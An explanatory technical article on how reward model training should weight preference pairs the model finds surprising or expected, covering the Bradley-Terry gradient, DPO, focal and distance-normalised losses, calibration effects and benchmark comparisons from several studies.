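# How reward model training should weight surprising and expected preference examples

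## Preference pairs, reward models and what makes a pair surprising

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for responses that people would judge better. Developers use reward models to train language models toward qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the preferred one. Partway through training, a reward model predicts many of these labels correctly and gets others badly wrong, and researchers disagree about which group should count for more in the next update.

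### Where pairs come from and where scores go

Comparisons became the usual training data for reward models because they are easy to give. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that demonstrations need someone who can already do the task well, and that a system trained on them struggles to outperform its teacher. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a person rating answers on a scale may have no idea whether one deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

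Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a typical pair in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response is "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The label favours the second response but doesn't record whether the annotator cared about the right name, the caveat or the fuller sentence. A reward model has to infer this from thousands of other pairs.

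*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference data for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 pairs, and the training set had 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model that predicted one contractor's labels perfectly would still get many of another's wrong.

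Other teams have collected preference pairs differently. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, asked annotators to compare video clips under two seconds long, recorded a tie as half a preference each way, and discarded any pair the annotator could not compare. Datasets have since grown far beyond what contractors can read. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents a set of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated, in which people control quality while language-model judges, guided by people, label pairs at scale. Zhao observes that if the losing response is always obviously bad, the reward model learns only coarse distinctions, and if the two responses are nearly alike, the labels become noisy and expensive.

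A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the same language model before RLHF. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Reward models also have simpler uses, such as picking the best of several sampled responses or filtering training data.

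Errors in the scores carry over into the language model, often in exaggerated form. Zhao gives the example of length. If annotators tend to prefer detailed answers because the terse ones left out qualifications, a reward model may reward length itself, and the language model then pads its answers. So the relative weight of different pairs affects how the finished system behaves.

### The Bradley-Terry loss and its gradient

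To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability. Nearly all of them use the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, a relative of the Elo system for rating chess players. Call the margin m the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other. The predicted probability of the label is the logistic function of the margin,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

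and the loss on the pair is −log p, with the natural logarithm. Equal scores give p = ½. Since only the difference enters, adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt changes nothing. The scores have no absolute zero, and it makes no sense to compare a score on one prompt with a score on another.

What moves the model during training is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the margin changes. The derivative of p with respect to m is p(1 − p), and the derivative of −log p with respect to p is −1/p. The chain rule multiplies them:

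d(−log p)/dm = −(1/p) · p(1 − p) = −(1 − p).

Gradient descent steps against this slope, so it raises the margin with a force of 1 − p. That quantity is the prediction error.

| Margin | p | Loss, −log p | Gradient factor, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| +1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

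The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is about twenty times as large for a pair at −3 as for a pair at +3. Most of that ratio comes from the positive side, where the model agrees with the label. The gradient less than doubles between a margin of 0, where the model is undecided, and a margin of −3, and it can never exceed 1. The loss itself has no upper limit and grows roughly linearly as the margin becomes more negative.

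Some methods shift this curve. *APLOT* (2025) subtracts a target from the margin before applying the logistic function, so a pair with a margin of +1 and a target of 1 gets a factor of 0.5 instead of the ordinary loss's 0.27. The factor becomes small only after the margin exceeds the target.

The size of a pair's update depends on more than the prediction error, 1 − p. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) splits it into that error and a second term, which depends on how far apart the two responses lie in the model's internal representation. For the final scoring layer, the gradient is the prediction error times the difference between the two representation vectors. If those vectors are almost the same, the update is small even when the error is large. Two equally surprising pairs can therefore change the model by quite different amounts, and a subtle reasoning pair tends to produce a smaller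 update than a safety pair whose responses differ in style and content.

### The same factor in DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It relies on a known result about the RLHF objective. For any reward r, the best language model under a KL penalty of strength β has the reference model's response probabilities, each multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled to sum to one. Solving for r gives β log [π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the trained model, π₀ the reference, x the prompt and y the response. The logarithmic part is called the implicit reward, and it is positive when training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference. The prompt term cancels when two responses to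 the same prompt are compared, so DPO can replace the margin with the difference in implicit rewards and keep the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. The loss gradient for a pair is then −β(1 − p) times the direction that makes the preferred response more probable and the other less. The factor 1 − p is the same as in the table, but the margin now measures change from the reference. At the first step π and π₀ are usually identical, so every margin is zero, every pair has p = ½, and no pair can count as surprising until training has begun.

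### Surprise, uncertainty and difficulty

Arguments about which pairs should count for more often slide between three properties that come apart in practice.

A pair is surprising when the current model gave its label a probability well below one half, so surprise depends on the label and cannot be known before the label arrives. Suppose the model's scores for two responses differ by 3. If the annotator picks the higher-scoring response, the pair has p = 0.95 and almost no effect. If the annotator picks the other, the pair has p = 0.05 and nearly the maximum effect. A pair's surprise also changes during training as the model's scores change.

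Uncertainty about a pair exists before anyone labels it, so it can guide the choice of which pairs to send to annotators. In the simplest case, the two scores are close, so either label would carry a moderate loss of about 0.69 and neither could be very surprising. But p may be near one half either because the responses are equally good or because the model hasn't seen enough similar data to tell them apart. To separate these causes, researchers often train several reward models and look at how far they disagree. Selecting examples by disagreement doesn't always help. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing clips this way did no better than choosing at random, and it slowed training down. Selection can even do harm when a language model supplies the labels. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that the judge's departures from human preference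 may balance out over an ordinary sample but stop balancing once an algorithm concentrates on particular comparisons.

A pair's difficulty is how late in training the model learns it, or how badly the model still does on it at the end. Measuring difficulty takes at least one training run. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), for instance, identifies difficult examples by high validation loss, which is loss on data held out from training. A pair that is surprising at step 100 is still easy if the model has learned it by step 500. Another pair can keep a negative margin to the end because its label is wrong, or because judging it takes knowledge the model lacks. The literature uses "hard" for pairs with a small margin, pairs with a negative margin and pairs that a model learns late, so interpreting a result about hard pairs requires knowing which measure the study used.

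### Weighting a pair or drawing it more often

A developer can make some pairs count for more by multiplying their loss by a weight or by sampling them more often. Suppose 100 pairs in a set of 1,000 should count triple. With weights, those 100 pairs have 300 of the 1,200 units of weight, or a quarter of the total. With sampling, each is three times as likely to be drawn as any of the other 900, so together they make up a quarter of the draws on average. The expected gradient points in the same direction with both methods.

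In *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) proved the general result for reinforcement learning, where agents often revisit past experiences in proportion to their prediction error. Any such sampling scheme has the same expected gradient as uniform sampling with a different loss. The argument also applies to preference pairs, so the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is equivalent on average to drawing pairs with probability proportional to 1 − p and applying a gradient of the same size to every drawn pair's margin. Here p is the probability the model gives to the preferred response.

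Sampling and weighting differ in variance, meaning how much the gradient fluctuates from one batch to the next. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that variance, measured at the network's output, is lowest when all the prioritization comes from sampling and every step has the same size. Weights mix large steps with small ones. Sampling also avoids spending computation on a pair with p = 0.999, which takes as long to process as any other and hardly changes the model. However, sampling needs a stored priority for every pair, and the priorities go out of date as the model changes, whereas a weight based on p needs only a number that the loss computation already produces. The practical difference may be small, because Fujimoto and colleagues replaced prioritized sampling with uniform sampling and an adjusted loss on a standard benchmark without reducing performance.

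Giving some examples more weight in the loss, or sampling them more often, changes what the model is optimizing. One study found that sampling examples by their error while using a squared-error loss is equivalent to minimizing a higher power of the error, which can favour outliers. Developers also make weighting decisions without calling them that. OpenAI's InstructGPT team divided the loss for each prompt by its number of pairs, so a pair from a nine-response ranking had one sixth of the weight of a pair from a four-response ranking.

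### Two benchmarks

Studies of weighting mostly report results on one of two kinds of test. *RewardBench* (2024) tests the reward model itself, measuring how often it scores the chosen response above the rejected one for prompts on chat, reasoning and safety. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly tests whether the model scores the one correct response above three others. This lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%, and models score about 20 points lower than on *RewardBench*.

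AlpacaEval tests the final language model. GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers the tested model's answer. GPT-4 Turbo favours long answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. This raised the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

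A higher score on the first kind of test doesn't guarantee a better language model. Malik and colleagues found that performance after RLHF can drop substantially when the reward model and the language model come from different model families, regardless of the reward model's benchmark score.

### The question and six answers

Partway through training, a reward model predicts a pair's label with some probability p. Researchers have defended six answers to the question of what factor a developer should then multiply that pair's loss by.

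- Use a factor of one for every pair, because the ordinary loss already pushes in proportion to the error and keeps predicted probabilities in line with how often labels occur.
- Give surprising pairs extra weight, since they mark what the model has yet to learn and the many easy pairs can drown them out.
- Discount surprising pairs, because a label that a reasonably good model finds very unlikely is often a mistake.
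- Leave out pairs that are too hard for the model at hand, on the view that trying to fit them damages what it could otherwise learn.
- Weight by uncertainty instead of error, which favours pairs near p = ½, where Fisher information (a measure of how much a label can reveal about the scores) is greatest.
- Estimate how much each pair improves performance on a chosen target, and weight it by that effect whether or not its label was surprising.

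## The case for the ordinary loss, which already weights by error

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss gives every pair a weight of one, but its gradient already scales each pair's influence by the prediction error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "a form of implicit hard-example mining". The guide places the largest gradients at pairs with similar scores, which is slightly inaccurate because pairs the model ranks wrongly get larger ones. A further weight for surprise would count the error twice. Counting it once brings the model's probabilities into line with people's actual preferences, and experiments have so far found little benefit from changing the weighting.

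### The same update in chess ratings and conditioning

Suppose a chess player rated 1800 beats one rated 2000. The Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(200/400)) = 0.24, so the win raises their rating by K × (1 − 0.24), where K is a step size that the chess federation chooses. With K = 20, the weaker player gains 15.2 points and the stronger player loses the same number. If the stronger player had won, they would have gained only 4.8 points, and the weaker player would have lost 4.8.

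A reward model does the same calculation in different units. A gap of 200 Elo points corresponds to a margin of 1.15 (200 × ln 10 / 400), so the model assigns the upset a probability of 0.24, and the prediction error is 0.76. If the two scores were free numbers instead of outputs of a network, a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.115 would raise the winner's score and lower the loser's by 0.087 each, which is equivalent to 15.2 Elo points.

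The Rescorla-Wagner rule, proposed in 1972 to explain animal conditioning, has the same form. It changes an expectation by a learning rate times the difference between the outcome and what the cues predicted. If a rat hears a tone and expects food with a strength of 0.24 out of 1, and food arrives, a learning rate of 0.115 raises the expectation by 0.087. The rule updates the expectation directly, whereas the Elo system and reward model training update scores that a logistic function converts into an expectation.

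Psychologists use both rules to model how people and animals work out an order from pairs. *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning* describes a version of Elo for such experiments, and *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* reports that models built on Rescorla-Wagner fit most of the published animal data reasonably well. *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* gives one reason scaling by error is useful. Its learners see eight items, A to H, and get feedback only on neighbouring pairs. Simple models whose updates ignore the current gap between two items learn only about A and H, because every other item wins as often as it loses. When expected results cause smaller updates than unexpected ones, the model recovers the whole order.

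Chess federations vary the step size, K, but not according to how surprising a result is. The international federation, FIDE, bases K on how settled a player's rating is, using K = 40 for newcomers and K = 10 for players who have reached 2400.

### Why the ordinary loss settles at the true frequency

Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the scores that make the observed labels most probable. In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues show that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that minimizing the logistic loss also minimizes the KL divergence between the distribution of human labels and the model's predictions, so the predicted probabilities move towards the win rates in the data.

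Take two responses, A and B, and suppose that 70% of annotators prefer A. Let q be the probability the model gives to A. A label for A pushes q up with a force of 1 − q, and a label for B pushes it down with a force of q. The average forces balance when

0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q,

so q = 0.70, and the margin is ln(7/3) = 0.85. At that point the labels for B still have a prediction error of 0.7, and the labels for A have an error of only 0.3. The B labels will stay surprising however long training goes on. Their larger push is what stops the majority from driving the model past 0.70.

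A weight that depends on p upsets this balance. Focal loss, a method from image recognition, multiplies −log p by (1 − p)^γ, commonly with γ = 2. Differentiating the product gives each label a force of

(1 − p)² × [(1 − p) − 2p ln p].

At q = 0.70, the labels for B now push about four times as hard in total as the labels for A, so q falls until the two sides balance at 0.58. Some implementations treat (1 − p)² as a constant when differentiating. The balance condition is then 0.7(1 − q)³ = 0.3q³, which gives q = 0.57.

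The opposite choice is a fixed weight of p, which discounts surprising labels. A DPO variant called FocalPO uses a factor of this kind. With a weight of p, a label for A pushes up with force q(1 − q), and a label for B pushes down with the same force. Since 70% of the labels are for A, the net force is 0.4q(1 − q). This is positive at every q below 1, so the model moves towards certainty and never reaches a balance.

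| Weight on each pair | Settles at, if 70% prefer A | Settles at, if 90% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| (1 − p)², differentiated (focal loss) | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| (1 − p)², fixed | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| p, fixed | moves towards 1 | moves towards 1 |

This argument applies only to weights that differ between the two possible labels, since only those shift the balance. If a developer doubles the weight of every safety pair, labels for A and labels for B both count double and the balance stays at 0.70. Any weight based on p shifts the balance unless p is one half.

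The result also assumes conditions that real training only roughly meets. Most datasets have a single label for each pair, so a model can learn a probability such as 70% only by treating many similar pairs alike. A large network that makes enough passes over the data can memorize each label, so that p approaches 1 on every training pair and no longer reflects the frequencies. That's one reason developers usually stop after one or two passes.

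### When a shifted probability matters

A probability of 0.58 puts A ahead of B, just as 0.70 does. With a fixed weight of (1 − p)^k, the settled margin is the true margin divided by k + 1. Every margin shrinks by the same factor, so the responses to a prompt keep their order. The differentiated focal loss has almost the same effect, shrinking margins to about 37% of their true size in both columns of the table. Neither which of 16 responses scores highest nor accuracy on *RewardBench* would change.

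The scale of the rewards does matter in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the result depends on the reward divided by the penalty strength β. Cutting every reward to 37% of its size therefore has the same effect as making β 2.7 times as large. Developers can undo this by tuning β. If they keep β fixed, the language model will stay closer to its reference, and they may attribute to the weighting what is due to an effectively stronger penalty.

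In DPO, the shift directly changes the language model. With β = 0.1, settling at 0.70 means training has multiplied the odds of A over B by about 4,800 relative to the reference model. Settling at 0.58 multiplies them by about 24. With the weight p, the odds keep growing without limit.

Probabilities also matter when a developer compares them with a threshold or adds them to other scores. A filter that keeps only responses with a predicted probability of at least 65% would keep A under the ordinary loss and drop it under focal loss. If a helpfulness model and a safety model were trained with different example weights, adding their scores would give more influence to the model whose scores had the larger scale.

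All this assumes that the model can match the frequency for every pair. When it can't, its scores are a compromise and the weights affect which pairs it gets wrong, so reweighting can change the ranking as well as the scale. Maximum likelihood still gives the closest overall fit in KL divergence, but that fit may not order the most pairs correctly. Only experiments can show which loss does.

### The Skywork comparison

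In the best-known experiment, *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on about 80,000 pairs with eight losses and scored each version on *RewardBench*.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
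| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy on single responses | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The ordinary loss came first, but it led focal loss by only 0.2 points. That lead comes entirely from Chat, where a difference of 1.5 points is about five of the benchmark's 358 Chat pairs. With one score for each loss, a gap that small could easily be chance. Hinge loss finished only half a point behind, even though it pushes equally on every pair whose margin is below a target and ignores how wrong the model is, which is another reason not to read much into the order of the top scores.

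Differentiating the tempered-log loss, which ranked low, shows that it multiplies the ordinary force by p raised to a power greater than one, so it strongly discounts surprising pairs. Compared with the ordinary loss, it gained 0.6 points on Chat and lost 4.0 on Chat Hard, which contains trickier comparisons. Focal loss did the opposite, losing 1.5 points on Chat and gaining 0.4 on Chat Hard. Both results are consistent with a tradeoff in which weighting by p improves accuracy on easy comparisons and reduces it on hard ones, with the ordinary loss in between.

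Liu and colleagues also learned that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. When they removed the affected pairs and retrained with the ordinary loss, the 27B model's average rose from 93.8 to 94.3, so this small change to the data affected the score more than the choice between the ordinary and focal losses did. Larger changes to the data had larger effects. The same Gemma model scored 88.1 after training on a public mixture of 700,000 pairs, 92.6 on the team's unfiltered 378,000, and 93.8 on the final 80,000.

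That filtering was a kind of weighting. The team dropped safety pairs of a type that an early reward model already ranked well. Adding the full set of adversarial safety pairs lowered general accuracy by more than it improved safety, so the team kept only the adversarial pairs that the earlier model had classified correctly. The ordinary loss therefore beat the alternatives only after the team had removed many pairs based on how a model scored them.

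The same approach has since worked on a much larger scale. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* trained plain Bradley-Terry models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million curated pairs and reports the best results on seven reward model benchmarks. The ordinary loss can therefore produce leading reward models, though another loss might have done as well or better on those pairs.

### The part of the gradient that is not error

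The ordinary loss weights the gradient at the margin by prediction error, but the size of the update to the whole network also depends on the distance between the two responses' representations. *When Distance Distracts* grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error and found that gradient size still rose steadily with distance within each group. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances on *RewardBench*. In one typical pair, two JavaScript functions differ only in the index at which they look for the letter "I".

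The proposed correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

average distance / distance between the pair's two representations,

where the average is a running one over recent batches. If it stands at 10, a pair at distance 5 gets a weight of 2 and a pair at distance 20 gets a weight of 0.5. The distance comes from the same forward pass that produces the scores, so the extra cost is negligible. The running average turned out to be necessary, because representations change scale during training. Without it the method scored 67.8, below the ordinary loss at 72.3.

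The experiments used two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and two sets of 80,000 pairs. One was a random sample from Unified-Feedback, which pools several public datasets, and the other was the cleaned Skywork set. The paper also tested three other changes to the loss on Unified-Feedback, providing a newer comparison to set beside the Skywork one. The figures are *RewardBench* averages.

| Loss, trained on Unified-Feedback | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
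|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 72.3 | 75.2 |
| Rated gap subtracted from the margin | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| Rated gap as a weight | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Label smoothing | 70.0 | 74.4 |
| NormBT | 73.6 | 77.0 |

Label smoothing, which treats each label as 90% certain, would settle at 0.66 in the 70% example. Both label smoothing and subtracting the rated gap did worse than the ordinary loss on both models. Weighting by the gap helped one model and hurt the other. NormBT was the only change that improved both. On the Skywork pairs, it raised their averages from 78.6 to 80.1 and from 80.3 to 81.5.

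Most of the improvement was in reasoning, where NormBT gained between 3.3 and 7.6 points across the four combinations of model and dataset. However, Llama trained on the Skywork pairs dropped 2.2 points on Chat and 1.1 on Safety. A repeat with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs found an average gain of 1.5 ± 0.6 points and a reasoning gain of 5.2 ± 2.1. The paper also used the Gemma reward models to choose the best of up to 402 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a larger reward model preferred NormBT's choices to those of every other loss.

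These results count against the ordinary loss as it stands, but not against the calibration argument. The distance between two responses is the same whichever one the annotator prefers, so NormBT gives both labels equal weight and the balance stays at 0.70. NormBT removes an unintended weight that came from the network's representations.

Distances can be small, though, either because the responses differ in one decisive detail, as the JavaScript functions do, or because they are near-duplicates whose label carries almost no information. NormBT gives extra weight to both kinds of pair. *When Distance Distracts* used curated or filtered data, with identically rated pairs already removed, and notes that noisier data may need additional handling. It also used stochastic gradient descent, whereas the Skywork team used AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter. Whether the gain would be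 as large with AdamW is an open question.

### Pairs on which little depends

Prediction error measures how wrong the model is about a label, but not how much the mistake matters. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two pairs, one whose true rewards differ by 0.01 and one whose true rewards differ by 10. If the model is undecided about both, the ordinary loss gives each a weight of 0.5, although a mistake on the second pair loses a thousand times as much reward.

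Zhang and colleagues train networks on problems such as orienteering, in which a traveller with a limited budget chooses which sites to visit and in what order. They can calculate the exact reward of any route, so they multiply each pair's loss by 1 + λ × (reward gap / average gap in the batch). With λ = 1 and a batch of only the two pairs above, the weights are about 1 and 3.

On orienteering problems with 100 sites, the size used in training, the weighted method collected an average reward of 33.29 and the unweighted one 33.26. On problems with 500 sites, without further training, the weighted method collected 74.9 and the unweighted one 35.7. This large difference isn't all due to the gap weight, because the version Zhang and colleagues tested also applies the loss to both orderings of every pair, which keeps the model from becoming confident about near-ties. A version with the gap weight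 but without the double ordering also trained more steadily than the unweighted method. They connect their weights to standard reinforcement learning, but state that this doesn't establish that the method is strictly superior.

Defenders of the ordinary loss can reply that human labels already reflect the size of the reward gap. If annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, they prefer the better response 50.25% of the time when the gap is 0.01 and 99.995% of the time when it is 10. For a model that starts undecided, the labels on the first pair nearly cancel and leave an average push of 0.0025, while those on the second leave 0.5, or 200 times as much. The problem in the routing example arises because exact rewards determine the labels, so the route that is better by 0.01 wins every comparison. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that exact rewards could be hard to obtain in other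 settings.

This reply works when the labels come from people who disagree on close choices. It fails when they come from one automatic judge that gives a pair the same label every time, however small the difference. Such labels are common. In nearly three quarters of the original Skywork pairs, another reward model scored five responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the preferred and rejected responses. The reply also fails when everyone agrees about something trivial. The frequency is 100% whether every annotator rejects an answer for a typing error or for a dangerous dose of a drug.

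The remaining option is to collect ratings of preference strength separately and use them as weights. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scale of 1 for slightly better, 3 for better and 10 for much better. *AdaJudge* (2026) combines a gentler square-root scaling with focal loss. *When Distance Distracts* reports results that suggest caution about such ratings, and proposes that models may overfit to noise in them.

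Weights of this kind also change what the model estimates. Suppose 70% of annotators find A slightly better and their labels get a weight of 1, while the other 30% find B better and their labels get a weight of 3. The total weight is then 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B, so the model gives A a probability of 0.44 and ranks the minority's choice first. With the square roots of the same weights, A would stay ahead at 0.57.

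## The case for giving surprising pairs extra weight

Suppose that, partway through training, a reward model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.95 in 950 of 1,000 pairs and 0.3 in the other 50. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.7 for each misranked pair and only 0.05 for each easy pair. But the magnitudes add up to 47.5 for the easy pairs and 35 for the misranked ones, so more than half of the total still comes from pairs the model already ranks correctly.

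Researchers who favour extra weight for surprising pairs think that the prediction error corrects this imbalance too weakly. They argue that one more easy pair teaches the model almost nothing, whereas an error shows something it has yet to learn. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a family of language models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, adds that a model can overfit to a large number of easy samples. Qi, Xu and Jin go further in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) and keep only the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins.

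### Boosting, hard examples and replay

The idea is much older than reward models. AdaBoost, a method from the 1990s, trains a series of simple classifiers. After each one, it reweights the examples so that those the classifier got wrong carry half the total weight. If a classifier gets 20 of 100 equally weighted examples wrong, each of those 20 then counts four times as much as each of the other 80.

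Hard example mining does something similar for object detection. Almost every patch of a photograph is background, so developers train the detector on the patches it mistakes for objects. Focal loss was developed for the same problem. In reinforcement learning, prioritized experience replay has an agent replay past experiences more often when its predictions about them were far off.

These precedents don't all carry over to preferences. A patch of empty sky contains no pedestrian, whoever labels it, so a detector that finds one there is wrong. But annotators often disagree about which response is better, so a reward model that contradicts one of their labels isn't always wrong.

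### Focal ranking losses

InternLM2's developers adapted focal loss to preference pairs. Their focal ranking loss is

L = −w log p, with w = (1 − 2 max(0, p − ½))^γ,

and they set γ to 2. If the model ranks a pair wrongly, p is below one half, the maximum is zero and the weight is 1. Once the model ranks the pair correctly, the weight falls towards zero as p rises. So the loss doesn't raise the weight of surprising pairs at all. It lowers the weight of the others, which has the same effect on their relative influence.

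The table gives the weights and resulting gradient factors at three probabilities. Its last column shows the weight in *AdaJudge*, which uses the simpler formula (1 − p)^γ.

| p | Ordinary gradient factor | InternLM2 weight | InternLM2 gradient factor | *AdaJudge* weight (γ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

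At p = 0.6 the InternLM2 weight is below 1, yet the gradient is larger than the ordinary one, because raising p lowers both the weight and the log loss it multiplies. Above p = ½ the weight equals 4(1 − p)², so the gradient factor is four times that of standard focal loss with γ = 2. The factor jumps from 0.5 just below p = ½ to 1.19 just above it, and stays higher than the ordinary factor until p reaches about 0.69. The pairs the model has only just ranked correctly therefore receive the largest gradient. If a developer treats the weight as a constant when differentiating, the jump disappears, and the factor is 0.26 at p = 0.6 and 0.004 at p = 0.9.

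Both versions reduce the influence of confidently correct pairs, as InternLM2's developers wanted. In the example of 1,000 pairs, the combined push of the 950 easy ones drops from 47.5 to about 1.4, while the 50 misranked pairs still contribute 35. However, differentiating the weight worsens calibration. When annotators split evenly on a pair, the predicted probability settles near 0.61 or 0.39 instead of 0.50.

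InternLM2's reward models learned from up to 2.4 million pairs, covering dialogue, poetry, summaries, code and mathematics. A mixture this large probably contains many easy pairs. But the developers also gave the reward model a different system prompt for each kind of preference, added a penalty that keeps scores between −5 and 5, and updated the model over three rounds of reinforcement learning. The finished language models' benchmark results reflect all of these choices together. In the Skywork comparison, which changed only the loss, focal loss with a penalty did slightly worse than the ordinary loss.

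*AdaJudge* uses a much milder weight, with γ between 0.5 and 0.9 depending on the model. With γ = 0.7, a pair at p = 0.3 has about four times the weight of a pair at p = 0.9, compared with 25 times in InternLM2. But unlike InternLM2's weight, the *AdaJudge* weight keeps rising for misranked pairs as p falls.

The improvement reported in *AdaJudge* comes from its main contribution, a new way of turning the network's internal representations into a score. On RM-Bench, a test of reward model accuracy in chat, mathematics, code and safety, this method raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 67.3 to 71.1. The baseline used the same training data and the same focal loss, so the 3.8-point gain reflects the new scoring method and is not evidence for or against the focal weight.

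### Keeping the lowest tenth

Qi, Xu and Jin's experiments come closer to a direct test, because they change only which pairs the model sees. Their selector consists of a language model already trained with DPO and the version of it from before that training. Both stay fixed, and they are used to compute each pair's DPO margin once, which gives the pair's implicit reward gap. Qi and colleagues keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps and train a different model on them with the ordinary loss. The selected pairs are therefore surprising or difficult for the selector, but may be easy for the model that learns from them.

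The selector was a Llama 3 model. For the reward model experiments, they trained Gemma 2 2B on SHP, which has 385,000 human-labelled pairs, and on three automatically labelled datasets: Skywork (77,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (61,000) and RLHFlow (100,000). They compared their selection with the full data, a random 10%, and three other ways of picking 10%, including Selective DPO, which leaves out difficult pairs. The table gives *RewardBench* scores as percentages.

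| Dataset | Total, all pairs | Total, lowest 10% | Total, random 10% | Reasoning, all pairs | Reasoning, lowest 10% | Reasoning, random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 56.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Skywork | 78.1 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 83.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 68.9 |
| RLHFlow | 75.6 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 77.2 | 69.9 | 75.6 |

The lowest-gap pairs had a higher total score than a random subset of the same size in every comparison, by between 1.3 and 4.0 points. They also beat the three other selection methods on every dataset except RLHFlow, where a method that favours text that is hard to compress scored 76.1. This is good evidence for choosing low-gap pairs when a developer can train on only a tenth of the data.

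The subset compares less favourably with the full dataset than Qi and colleagues suggest. They write that it surpasses the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but it wins 11 of the 20 comparisons in their results table, which cover four categories and a total for each dataset. It wins the total only on SHP. They label these totals averages, but the totals don't equal the plain means of the four categories. With plain means, the subset would lead on every dataset but Skywork, so the result on UltraFeedback and RLHFlow depends on the choice of average.

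The clearest loss was in reasoning, where the Skywork score fell from 83.5 with all the pairs to 61.4 with the selected tenth. A random tenth scored 63.4, so about 20 of the 22 points were lost by using less data and about 2 by choosing low-gap pairs. The selected pairs also did worse than random ones on SHP and, by almost 6 points, on RLHFlow. These results weaken the premise that the pairs a model finds easy are redundant. Many of the discarded pairs evidently taught something about reasoning, even though the selector already ranked them correctly.

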